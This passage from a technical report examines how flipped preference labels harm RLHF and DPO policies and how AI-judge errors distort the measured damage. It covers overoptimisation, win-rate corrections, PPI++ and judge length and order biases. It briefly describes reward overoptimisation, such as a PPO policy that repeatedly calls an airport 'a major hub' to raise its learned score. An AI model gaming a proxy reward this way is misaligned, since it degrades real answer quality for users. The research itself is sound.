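The other method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), is a form of reinforcement learning that changes the policy's weights in many small steps. At each step the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes high-scoring responses more likely. PPO also subtracts β times a response's log-ratio from its score, the same drift penalty as in DPO's objective.

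Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the responses, so attenuation, which shrinks every score by the same factor, doesn't change which response it picks. When label noise harms best-of-n, the cause must be mistakes in the ranking. PPO trades the score against a penalty, so attenuation makes the policy move less.

#### AlpacaFarm

*AlpacaFarm* reproduced the overoptimization seen with human labels when it combined 13 simulated annotators and flipped 25% of the labels, but not when it used a single GPT-4 prompt. With the single prompt, picking the best of 1,024 responses also looked much better than PPO, a ranking that strongly disagreed with the human results.

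*AlpacaFarm* measured each source's inconsistency as how often one annotation differed from the majority of three others. The rate was 35% for people, 10% for the single GPT-4 prompt, 26% for the pool without flips and 43% for the pool with flips. The pool with flips, which reproduced overoptimization, was therefore somewhat noisier than the human annotators.

An ablation separated the effect of the label flips from that of the annotator pool. The researchers trained reward models on labels from the pool and from the single prompt, with and without flips, and used the models for best-of-n selection. Without flips, the win rate kept rising with n for both label sources. The flips accounted for most of the overoptimization, though it was strongest with flips and the pool together.

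They also compared flip rates of 0, 17.5, 25 and 35%. Overoptimization grew roughly with the flip rate, and they chose 25% for the simulator because it was the lowest rate at which overoptimization appeared. The match with human data is therefore partly a result of tuning. The match is good evidence that random flips can cause the rise and fall, but weaker evidence that people make random errors at that rate.

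PPO ran for 390 steps, but its performance peaked after 40 to 80, and best-of-n did best at around n = 16. An experiment that evaluated only the final PPO step would have measured policies far past their best.

*AlpacaFarm* also includes a rare human evaluation of the final policies, in which annotators compared each policy's responses with those from Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. A PPO policy trained on the noisy simulated labels won 43% of the time, and a similar one trained on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt won 50%. The starting model won 44%. The two PPO policies came from steps 40 and 30, close to where PPO peaks, so noisy labels seem to have removed the whole benefit of preference training even without a long run. But the two sets of labels came from different annotators and also differed in noise, so the flips may not explain the full seven-point gap.

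#### Coste and colleagues

Coste and colleagues could track the true score throughout training with their gold reward model. They ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500 and PPO for 3,000 steps, with and without label flips. Overoptimization was hard to see in best-of-n at the values of n they could feasibly run, so they used the 25% flips to make it visible when reproducing earlier results.

Overoptimization was easier to see with PPO. With a single reward model trained on 25% flipped labels, preventing it required a penalty of β = 0.2, which substantially reduced the final gold score. When the reward was instead the lowest score of five reward models, or included a penalty for disagreement among the five, β = 0.01 was enough to prevent overoptimization without notably reducing performance.

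Their results suggest that much of the late damage from label noise comes from errors specific to one reward model. The five models had the same training data and differed only in their random seeds, yet a response that one model scored too highly was often not overrated by all five. Combining the models improved the final best-of-n score over a single model by up to about 30% without label noise and up to about 75% with 25% of labels flipped. The benefit also held at 35% flips. Experiments with one reward model and with five could therefore show very different damage from the same labels.

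One PPO policy trained on a single reward model showed overoptimization when asked for the closest airport to Seattle. It named the right airport, then repeatedly wrote that it was a major hub. In Wu's experiments, the correlation between a response's score and its length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with 50% of labels flipped. This may explain the repetition, since a reward model may rely on length when the labels carry little information about quality.

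Coste and colleagues also found that a reward model's validation loss, a measure of its errors on held-out pairs, didn't predict whether it would lead to overoptimization. In one set of five, the model with the highest loss avoided overoptimization, while others with lower losses led to it.

### Three ways to read a training curve

Suppose a researcher trains one policy on clean labels and one on noisy labels, and saves both at several points during training. Each policy's gain is its improvement in true quality over the starting model, in standard deviations. There are three common ways to turn the two gain curves into a single measure of damage. The numbers below are invented.

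| Training step | Clean labels: KL | Clean labels: gain | Noisy labels: KL | Noisy labels: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 1.1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 2,000 | 16 | 1.2 | 9 | 1.0 |
| 4,000 | 25 | 1.1 | 16 | 0.5 |

The noisy-label policy moves away from the starting model more slowly because its learned preferences are weaker. It also peaks at a shorter distance and then declines faster.

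| Way of comparing | Calculation | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| At a fixed step (4,000) | 1.1 − 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Each policy at its peak | 1.2 − 1.0 | 0.2 |
| At equal KL (4) | 0.8 − 0.8 | 0.0 |

The same two training runs can show large damage, small damage or none, depending on how damage is measured and at which step or distance. Fixed-step damage is only 0.2 at step 500, while equal-distance damage is 0.7 at a KL of 16, the largest figure.

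Comparing the two policies at a fixed step follows the definition of policy damage most literally, because both get the same amount of training. It also needs only one evaluation per policy. But the step is often arbitrary. For example, in the 2026 experiments on robust versions of DPO, one study stops after one epoch and another after two. The same number of steps can also mean different amounts of optimisation. When Coste and colleagues switched to their largest reward model, PPO changed the policy more slowly, so they doubled the run to 6,000 steps. The longer run showed the gap between single and combined reward models more clearly.

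Comparing each policy at its peak excludes the damage that early stopping could avoid. This suits a developer who can test quality often during training. But finding the peak requires the true score, because the learned reward doesn't show where it is. A developer without regular human evaluations would probably stop too late and lose more than the peak comparison suggests. The highest of several imprecise measurements also tends to be too high, so a researcher should choose the stopping point on one set of prompts and measure quality on another.

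Comparing policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model shows how much quality each gained for the same amount of change. This distinguishes a policy that learned the wrong things from one that learned the right things slowly. If the quality curves match at equal KL and differ only at equal steps, a lower β or a longer run might recover much of the lost quality.

Two policies with equal KL from the starting model can still differ in quality, because one may have become more accurate and the other more long-winded. KL figures also aren't comparable across methods. Coste and colleagues reached a KL of 8.4 with best-of-n, while their PPO plots extend to 150.

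Aouad and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that the possible gain grows roughly as √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of preference pairs and K is the KL budget. The budget limits the gain when K is small, and the amount of data limits it when K is large. Two policies compared after a small KL change may therefore look equally good because neither has changed enough for the quality of its labels to matter much.

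The same caution applies to DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to overoptimise. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work that found a similar rise and fall in quality for direct methods. With only one checkpoint per flip rate, readers of a DPO experiment can't tell whether the noisy-label policy was still improving or already getting worse. Reporting the quality and KL of both policies at several checkpoints would let readers make all three comparisons.

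## AI judges and their errors

Human comparisons at every flip rate are expensive, so researchers usually rely on an AI judge, such as Luo and colleagues' reward model or Kim and colleagues' GPT-4o-mini. Every judge makes mistakes. If a judge errs equally often on every policy, the measured damage from label noise is smaller than the true damage, and a simple formula can correct it. If its error rate varies between policies, the measured damage can be too small, too large or even negative, and the same formula can make the estimate less accurate.

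### Sensitivity and specificity

Assume for now that human judgments are correct and that there are no ties. Let w be the true win rate, the share of test prompts on which people would prefer the policy's response to the comparison model's. The judge's sensitivity, q1, is the chance that it picks the policy's response when that response is better. Its specificity, q0, is the chance that it picks the comparison model's response when that one is better.

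The policy gets credit for the real wins that the judge recognises and for the losses that the judge mistakes for wins. The observed win rate is therefore

p = w·q1 + (1 − w)(1 − q0)

Suppose label noise lowers a policy's true win rate from 75% to 45%, and the judge is right 80% of the time for both the clean-label and noisy-label policies. The clean-label policy wins 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of the judge's comparisons, and the noisy-label policy wins 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.2 = 47%. The reported win rate therefore falls by 18 points when the true win rate falls by 30.

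| Judge accuracy (q1 = q0) | True 75% appears as | True 45% appears as | Reported fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 45% | 30 points |
| 90% | 70% | 46% | 24 points |
| 80% | 65% | 47% | 18 points |
| 70% | 60% | 48% | 12 points |
| 60% | 55% | 49% | 6 points |

A judge that errs equally often in both directions pulls every win rate toward 50%. If it errs at rate e, the gap between two win rates is multiplied by 1 − 2e, just as random label flips at rate e shrink a preference. When the judge's two accuracy rates, q0 and q1, differ, the factor is J = q0 + q1 − 1, known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random.

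Solving the equation for w gives a correction:

w = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

In the example, (0.47 + 0.8 − 1)/0.6 returns the true 45%. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) applied it to AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They estimate q1 and q0 from a calibration set, a sample of response pairs that both people and the judge have labelled.

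Errors by current AI judges can make a policy's decline look much smaller than it is. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested several judges on 1,997 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models. The most accurate judge agreed with 74.2% of the votes. If it erred equally often in both directions, it would report a 30-point fall in win rate as about 15 points. Under the same assumption, if the judge in Luo and colleagues' experiment was right 80% of the time, their 15.5-point drop in win rate corresponds to a true drop of about 26 points.

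Part of that disagreement comes from human inconsistency, though. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree with one another or settle their differences by a fixed rule. If the human labels contain random errors of their own, the corrected win rate estimates how people would vote, mistakes included, and still understates the difference in quality.

### When judge error depends on the policy

The correction assumes that q1 and q0 are the same for every policy. Judge error is called differential when its rate differs between the policies being compared.

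Suppose a policy and the comparison model are equally good, so w is 50%. For this pair, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so it recognises 90% of the policy's real wins but also counts 30% of its losses as wins. The observed win rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%, which makes the policy look clearly better than the comparison model.

Label noise can cause this by changing how a policy writes. Suppose the judge favours long answers and the policy's answers grow longer as the flip rate rises. Such growth is plausible, since Wu found that reward models trained on noisier labels rewarded length more. The comparison model's answers stay the same, so at high flip rates the policy's answer is usually longer. The judge then picks it more often whether or not it is better, which raises q1 and lowers q0.

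The invented numbers below show what happens to the measured damage.

| | True win rate | q1 | q0 | Observed | Corrected with the clean policy's rates | Corrected with its own rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label policy | 75% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 65% | 75% | 75% |
| Noisy-label policy | 50% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 60% | 67% | 50% |
| Damage | 25 points | | | 5 points | 8 points | 25 points |

The judge's raw scores show only one fifth of the damage. Correcting the scores at every flip rate with error rates measured once, on the clean-label policy, recovers very little of the rest. For the noisy-label policy, this correction moves the estimate further from the true value, from 60% to 67%.

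Write the clean-label policy's rates with a c and the noisy-label policy's with an n. Putting the noisy policy's observed win rate into a correction built from the clean policy's rates gives

estimate = (J_n / J_c)·w + (q0_c − q0_n) / J_c

The last term is an error that doesn't depend on how good the policy is. Here it is 0.1/0.6, or about 17 points. A weaker judge makes it larger. If J were 0.3 for both policies, the same difference in specificity would add 33 points.

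The bias can also go the other way. If label noise made the answers shorter, the noisy-label policy might have q1 = 0.7 and q0 = 0.9. Its observed win rate would be 40%, and the correction based on the clean policy would give 42 points of damage instead of 25.

An AI judge's error rate can differ between policies even if the judge has no bias toward length or style, because judges are probably more accurate when one response is clearly better than when the two are close. A policy trained on clean labels may win by wide margins, which the judge scores correctly, while a policy trained on noisy labels may win narrowly, so the judge misses some of its wins.

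Measurements on real models suggest that error rates vary between pairs of models. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to compare Claude Opus 4 with three other models on Chatbot Arena prompts. The judge's specificity was 0.74 when the opponent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.44 for Qwen3-235B. Each estimate rests on fewer than 50 human votes and could easily be off by 0.2, but a spread this wide makes a single error rate for the judge hard to defend.

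### Length-controlled win rates

Researchers can also try to remove the effect of length from the scores directly. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) does this for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's.

They first showed how much length mattered. The baseline, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, won only 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when they told it to be as concise as possible, and 64.3% when they asked it for as much detail as possible.

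Their method fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For a fixed baseline, the log-odds that the model beats it on instruction x are

θ + φ·tanh(Δ/s) + ψ·γ_x

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, Δ is the difference in length between the two responses, and s is the standard deviation of Δ. Because tanh levels off, an answer that is already much longer gains little from extra length. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model, and γ_x measures how hard the instruction is for the baseline. Dubois and colleagues compute the length-controlled win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the predicted probabilities over all instructions.

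With this control, the baseline's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the three prompts. The rank correlation between AlpacaEval's and Chatbot Arena's rankings of 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase could still be due to chance (p = 0.07).

The method worked less well for some other models. It narrowed the gap between the concise and detailed prompts from 13.8 to 12.2 points for one earlier version of GPT-4, and from 15.2 to 12.1 points for Claude 2.1. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a very short answer can leave out something useful.

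This method relies on three assumptions. The regression gives length the same effect on the log-odds for every instruction, so it can't represent a judge that rewards length in essays but not in arithmetic. It adjusts only for length, although a policy could also gain undeserved wins through lists or a confident tone. It also treats any advantage that tracks length as undeserved, so if label noise makes a policy ramble and readers dislike rambling, the control may remove part of the real damage.

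Length control also doesn't correct ordinary judge error. If the judge is right 80% of the time on answers of equal length, the length-controlled estimate of damage will still be too low. Dubois and colleagues fit φ separately for each model, which is useful because the adjustment can then differ between the clean-label policy and the noisy-label one.

### What the simple correction costs

Lee and colleagues also derived a confidence interval for the corrected win rate. Its approximate variance is

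[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − w)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + w²·q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / J²

where n is the number of test prompts, m1 is the number of calibration pairs on which people preferred the policy, and m0 is the number on which they preferred the comparison model. Running the judge on more prompts reduces only the first term. The other two depend on human labels, and dividing by J² magnifies everything. With J = 0.6, the variance is 2.8 times what it would be without the division.

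Lee and colleagues tested the method on six older models from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes as the calibration set. The raw win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction removed most of the bias. Across 100 random splits of the data, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95 to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

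With a more accurate judge, the correction sometimes made the ranking worse. Raw verdicts from GPT-4.1 put the six models in the right order in 86% of the splits, and the corrected scores did so in 46%. When Lee and colleagues raised the calibration share to 40%, the corrected scores did better, at 75% against 61% for the raw verdicts. The raw verdicts from Gemini 3 Flash never gave the right order, and the corrected ones did so 37% of the time.

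A researcher with human labels could instead ignore the judge and use the share of pairs on which people preferred the policy. Lee and colleagues found that when q1 and q0 are equal, their correction beats this estimate only if the judge is right more than about 85% of the time, even with unlimited test prompts. None of the seven judges they compared against this threshold met it on Chatbot Arena, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, where judging was easier. The 80% judge in the example above falls short, so a researcher would learn more from the human labels alone.

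### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses human labels more efficiently. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientific data in general, where a model can label everything and people can label only a little. For a win rate it works like this, with invented numbers:

1. The judge compares the policy with the comparison model on 2,000 prompts, and the policy wins 60% of them.
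2. People and the judge both label another 200 pairs, on prompts drawn at random from the same source. People prefer the policy on 51% and the judge prefers it on 61%.
3. The difference, 10 points, is an estimate of how much the judge overrates this policy.
4. Subtracting it from the large sample's result gives 60 − 10 = 50%.
5. The variance is the sum of two parts: the judge's win rate over 2,000 prompts, and the difference between judge and human over 200. If the two disagree on a fifth of the pairs, the 95% interval is about ±6.4 points.

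The 200 human labels alone would give 51% ± 6.9 points, so the judge has helped only slightly. Subtracting the judge's average error doesn't require q1 and q0 to be equal or known, and the method assumes nothing about how the judge works.

Prediction-powered inference needs human labels, and *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the judge must not have learned from the same data. A reward model trained on HH-RLHF, for example, would look more accurate than it is on HH-RLHF's human labels, and the confidence interval would be too narrow.

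A judge with many errors can make the basic method worse than human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) prevents this by adjusting how much weight the judge gets:

w = h + λ(p_large − p_small)

h is the human win rate on the labelled pairs, p_large is the judge's win rate on the large sample, and p_small is the judge's win rate on the labelled pairs. Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. In the example, the best λ is about 0.57, which gives 51 + 0.57 × (60 − 61) = 50.4%, with an interval of about ±5.6 points.

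### Comparing the estimators

Chen and colleagues compared these methods with one another and with maximum likelihood, which finds the values of w, q1 and q0 that make all the observed labels most probable. They used 414 to 494 human votes for each of the three model pairs involving Claude Opus 4, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. In each of 1,000 trials, they used a random tenth of the votes as the calibration set, and they recorded how often each method's 90% interval contained the win rate from all the human votes.

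| Method | How often the interval held the true win rate | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge verdicts | from near 100% down to 0% | not comparable |
| Simple correction | 100% | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | slightly above 90% | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| PPI++ and maximum likelihood | about 90% | 0.27 to 0.30 |

An interval 0.96 wide covers almost every possible win rate. The simple correction gave such a wide interval because the judges were weak. This correction divides by J, which was between 0.14 and 0.46 across the six combinations of judge and model pair, and dividing by 0.14 multiplies sampling errors by about seven. Chen and colleagues also proved that with large samples, basic prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the simple correction unless the judge is perfect. For binary labels, PPI++ and maximum likelihood are as precise as any method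 can be.

Even the best methods gained little from these judges. The 41 to 49 human votes in each calibration set would alone give a 90% interval about 0.25 wide by the usual formula, slightly narrower than the PPI++ interval.

Chen and colleagues' variance formulas also give the number of human labels a study needs. The table assumes a true win rate of 50%, a judge that is right 80% of the time, unlimited judged prompts, and a target margin of error of ±5 points at 95% confidence.

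| Method | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | about 384 |
| Simple correction | about 683 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | about 307 |
| PPI++ | about 246 |

Under these conditions, PPI++ reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction J². The reduction is 36% for this judge and 64% for one that is right 90% of the time, but only 2% when J is 0.14. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives sample-size formulas that likewise reduce to the classical ones when the judge's labels carry no information. It also warns that treating the judge's labels as human labels overstates a study's statistical power.

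Policy damage is a difference between two win rates, so measuring it takes more labels than measuring a single win rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true damage of 10 points near a 50% win rate, a study would need about 390 human labels per policy without a judge, or about 250 with PPI++ and the 80% judge. At 250 labels per policy, a study with four flip rates would need about 1,000. It may need fewer if people judge every policy on the same prompts.

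### Reusing one calibration set

A thousand human labels are expensive, so researchers may be tempted to calibrate the judge once on the clean-label policy and reuse the result.

Basic prediction-powered inference does not change the measured damage if the judge's bias is estimated on the clean-label policy and applied to both policies, because the correction cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time and reports 65% for a clean-label policy whose true score is 75%. The measured bias is −10 points, so the corrected score is 75%. The same correction raises the noisy-label policy from 47% to 57%, although its true score is 45%. The measured damage is 18 points, the same as with the raw verdicts, while the true damage is 30 points.

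The simple correction would get this case right. When label noise makes a policy worse, the true win rate differs between the calibration set and the test set. Lee and colleagues' main argument for the correction is that it works despite such a difference, as long as q1 and q0 stay the same. They add that changes in response length, style or type of prompt could break that condition.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when it breaks. He compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with an answer key, so he knew the true difference in accuracy. Two other models judged whether each answer was correct.

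On the biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts as judge put it 12.7 points behind. The simple correction with a shared calibration set put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Calibrating the simple correction separately for each model avoided this confident error, but widened the interval to between 64 points behind and 53 points ahead.

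PPI++ with separate calibration gave the right sign but overestimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points did not include the true value. Fiedler concluded that no method is reliable when the judge is this poor. He also showed that PPI++ with a shared calibration set, adjusted for the change in win rate, becomes the simple correction.

He recommends checking J for each model, and the difference between the two values, before sharing a calibration set. A small difference doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On the mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero, but Gemma still appeared clearly behind after the shared correction, when the two models were almost exactly equal. The invented example with a 50% true win rate shows one way this can happen. J is 0.6 for both policies, so the difference is zero, but the judge favours one policy's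 answers. A label-noise study should therefore compare q1 and q0 separately.

Policies trained from the same starting model at different flip rates probably resemble each other much more than Gemma and Qwen do, since those two come from different companies. The distortion may therefore be smaller in a label-noise experiment, at least at low flip rates. Lee, Chen, Fiedler and their colleagues didn't measure judge error on such policies, so its size there is an open question.

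### Order, length and juries

In a 2026 audit, Yang and colleagues measured two familiar biases in eight AI judges. Four were sizes of the open model Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four were successive releases of MiniMax M2. They tested for these biases on LLMBar, a set of 419 response pairs designed to be hard to judge, so the rates on ordinary pairs may be lower.

Swapping the order of the two responses changed the verdict on 32.0% of pairs for the smallest Qwen model and on 11.7 to 14.7% for the MiniMax models. Verbosity bias, measured by padding responses with harmless generic text, was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. More accurate judges were less sensitive to order, but none was free of either bias.

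Putting the policy's response first on a random half of the prompts keeps the judge's position bias from consistently helping or hurting the policy, but it doesn't restore the information lost when a verdict depends only on the order. The policy wins such comparisons half the time whatever its quality, so a judge that changes 14.7% of its verdicts when the order is swapped shrinks the measured damage by about 15%, before any other errors. Running every comparison in both orders and counting a changed verdict as a tie gives the same average with less randomness.

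Randomizing the order doesn't remove a bias toward length, because the longer response is longer in either position.

Some researchers take a majority vote of several judges, which helps if the judges make different mistakes. Yang and colleagues sampled the same judge several times on each pair and measured how strongly its errors were correlated, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. On LLMBar the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen model was right on 46.3% of pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

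The standard formula for correlated votes explains this. K votes with an error correlation of ρ are equivalent to K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent votes. At a correlation of 0.7, five votes are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones, and no number of votes can exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.4. Combining different judges also did worse than independent errors would predict. Shared bias further limits a jury's use for measuring policy damage. If all its members favour long answers, adding more of them makes the result more consistent but no less biased.

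Human labels make a large panel more useful. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) combined 38 to 174 judges on four benchmarks of response pairs with known answers. It used half of each benchmark to estimate each judge's reliability and adjust the combined probability. On the other half, the full panel predicted the answers better than the five most accurate judges did. On RewardBench 2, the average log loss, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, was 0.006 with all 174 judges and 0.013 with five. Weak judges helped because the calibration could make use of their mistakes. In principle, a judge that is wrong 70% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, since its votes can be reversed.

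Li's theory assumes that judges err independently, though the advantage held when he removed closely related judges. His calibration and test pairs also came from the same benchmark. Weights learned on responses from a clean-label policy could fail on responses from a noisy-label policy, for the same reason that using a shared q1 and q0 can fail.

### Checks for a label-noise study

The most useful check is to calibrate the judge at each flip rate. People label a random sample of each policy's comparisons, and researchers report q1 and q0 with their intervals and use PPI++ for the win rates. If there are only enough labels for two calibration sets, they should come from the clean-label policy and the one with the highest flip rate, where any change in the judge's errors is likely to be largest. If q1 and q0 are similar for these two policies, it is reasonable to use the same values for the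 policies in between. Lee and colleagues also suggest estimating error rates separately for short and long responses, correcting each group and then combining them. This would address the most likely cause of a change in the judge's errors using the same labels.

Researchers without human labels can still calculate how biased their judge would have to be to explain a result. If a policy is as good as the comparison model, its expected observed win rate is 50% + (q1 − q0)/2, where q1 is the judge's sensitivity and q0 is its specificity. To produce the 34.5% that Luo and colleagues reported at 30% flips, specificity would have to exceed sensitivity by 31 points. Chen and colleagues measured a gap of that size when GPT-4o-mini compared Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but there sensitivity exceeded specificity. Such a large gap seems unlikely between two policies trained from the same starting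 model. A 10-point gap is more plausible, but it would explain only 5 of the 15.5 points by which the win rate fell below 50%. Some of the measured damage is therefore probably real, even if the judge was biased.

The study should randomize the order of the responses, which takes no extra judge calls, and report how often the verdict changes when the order is reversed, separately for each flip rate. If noise makes the policy's responses harder to tell apart from the comparison model's, verdicts will change more often at higher flip rates, and the measured damage will shrink by a different factor at each rate.

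The study should report the average response length of every policy and of the comparison model, along with both raw and length-controlled win rates. If length changes with the flip rate, a padding test can show how much length affects the judge. The researcher adds harmless text to the clean-label policy's answers until they are as long as the noisy-label policy's, then runs the judge again. If the padded answers have a win rate several points higher than the originals, the noisy-label policy has probably lost more quality than its win rate suggests.

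## Win rates and the choice of comparison model

Even with a perfect judge, a win rate depends on the comparison model. A policy that wins 60% of its comparisons may have lost most of the benefit of preference training or none of it, depending on which model wrote the other responses. Win rate is also a nonlinear function of quality, so the same loss of quality can lower the win rate more at one flip rate than at another.

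### Four comparison models and the question each answers

In 2024, Gao and colleagues compared each policy with its starting model, the model before preference training. This comparison shows whether the training helped at all.

Luo and colleagues compared the noisy-label policy with one trained by DPO on the unflipped labels, with the same training budget. A win rate of 50% then means that the noise did no visible harm, so this comparison matches the definition of policy damage most closely.

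Comparing a new method with ordinary DPO trained on the same noisy labels helps a developer with noisy data choose a training method. It can't measure the damage from the noise, because ordinary DPO scores 50% against itself at every flip rate. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) made this comparison in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on TL;DR and HH-RLHF with 20, 30 or 40% of the labels flipped, using a method that learns a weight for each preference pair. On HH-RLHF, the method's win rate against ordinary DPO rose from 65.1% at 20% flips to 74.0% at 30%. The extra flips are unlikely to have improved the method's policy, so ordinary DPO probably got worse faster.

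*AlpacaFarm* compared every policy with a fixed outside model, Davinci003, on 805 instructions. According to its simulated annotators, the starting model won 36.7% of the time and a DPO policy won 46.8%. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO policies trained on different selections of prompts using AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, which also have fixed comparison models. Win rates against a fixed model can be compared across experiments if the judge and the prompts also stay the same. Measuring damage this way requires win rates for both the clean-label policy and the noisy-label policy.

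Some papers use more than one comparison model. In their flip-rate experiment, Cho and colleagues compared policies with DPO trained on clean labels. In another test, they replaced up to 30% of the pairs with pairs of equally rated responses and compared their method with DPO trained on the same altered data. Their method's win rate rose from 8.3 to 18.5 points above 50% as the share of tied pairs increased. Some or all of that growth may come from ordinary DPO getting worse.

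This example uses invented numbers to show what a 60% win rate would mean in each case. Measured in standard deviations of the difference between two models' responses, a 60% win rate is a quality lead of about 0.25.

| Comparison model | Its quality | Quality of a policy that wins 60% | Compared with clean-label DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0.25 | much worse |
| DPO on clean labels | 1.0 | 1.25 | better |
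| DPO on the same noisy labels | 0.4 | 0.65 | worse, but better than ordinary DPO on noisy labels |
| Fixed outside model | 0.8 | 1.05 | about the same |

### Why equal losses look unequal

Take a random prompt and subtract the quality of the comparison model's response from the quality of the policy's. Suppose these differences follow a normal distribution with mean d and standard deviation 1. The policy wins whenever the difference is positive, so

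win rate = P(difference > 0) = Φ(d)

The cumulative normal distribution Φ is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. A 0.1 drop in quality therefore lowers the win rate by about 4 percentage points when the win rate is near 50%, but by only about 1 point when it is near 95%.

The same loss of 0.5 in d therefore lowers one policy's win rate from 95% to 87% (d falls from 1.64 to 1.14) and another's from 60% to 40% (from 0.25 to −0.25).

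The starting point on the curve varies a lot between test sets. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter DPO policy beat its starting model on 95% of prompts from Vicuna, a set of 80 questions, but on only 67% of prompts from HH-RLHF, a set of dialogues about helpfulness and safety. If label noise damaged this policy by 0.5 on both sets, its win rate against the starting model would fall by about 8 points on Vicuna and 19 on HH-RLHF. A researcher might wrongly conclude that noise does more harm to dialogue about helpfulness and safety.

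### Attenuation on the win-rate scale

Suppose that label flips shrink the policy's lead over the starting model by the attenuation factor, from 2 with clean labels to 2(1 − 2ε). The table illustrates this case with hypothetical values. It also gives the log-odds of the win rate w, log(w/(1 − w)), and the win rate each policy would have against the clean-label policy.

| Flip rate | Lead over starting model (d) | Win rate against starting model | Drop from previous row | Log-odds | Win rate against clean-label policy |
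|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 97.7% | | 3.76 | 50.0% |
| 10% | 1.6 | 94.5% | 3.2 | 2.85 | 34.5% |
| 20% | 1.2 | 88.5% | 6.0 | 2.04 | 21.2% |
| 30% | 0.8 | 78.8% | 9.7 | 1.31 | 11.5% |
| 40% | 0.4 | 65.5% | 13.3 | 0.64 | 5.5% |
| 50% | 0.0 | 50.0% | 15.5 | 0.00 | 2.3% |

Each step lowers quality by 0.4, but the drop in win rate against the starting model grows from 3 points at the first step to 15 at the last. Against the clean-label policy, the drop shrinks from 15.5 points to 3.2. The first comparison would suggest that language models tolerate a little noise and then collapse, and the second that a little noise causes most of the harm, even though the policies are identical.

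The table assumes that the spread of the differences stays at 1 as noise increases. That is reasonable if most of the spread comes from randomness in sampling the responses, as it may in Gao and colleagues' experiments. But Qu and Cho and their colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, so the spread in their experiments may shrink along with the lead. If noise halved the gain on every prompt, the trained model would still win on the same prompts, and its win rate against the starting model wouldn't change.

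### How much of the published steepening this explains

The illustration's drops of 3.2, 6.0 and 9.7 points reproduce the gradual decline that Gao and colleagues found below 30% noise. Its last drop, 15.5 points, is only half to three quarters of the 20 to 30 points they found above 40% noise.

A larger lead with clean labels would make the last drop bigger, but not by enough. For the formula to give a 20-point drop, the clean-label policy would have to beat the starting model on 99.6% of prompts, and for a 30-point drop, on practically all of them. In Cho and colleagues' main results, DPO's highest win rate against its starting model is 95.6%, for a 7-billion-parameter model on Vicuna.

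The remaining drop therefore has another cause, most likely limited data. Flipping 40% of the labels makes the preference very weak, and a fixed number of pairs may be too few to detect it. Quality would then fall faster at high noise than the factor 1 − 2ε predicts.

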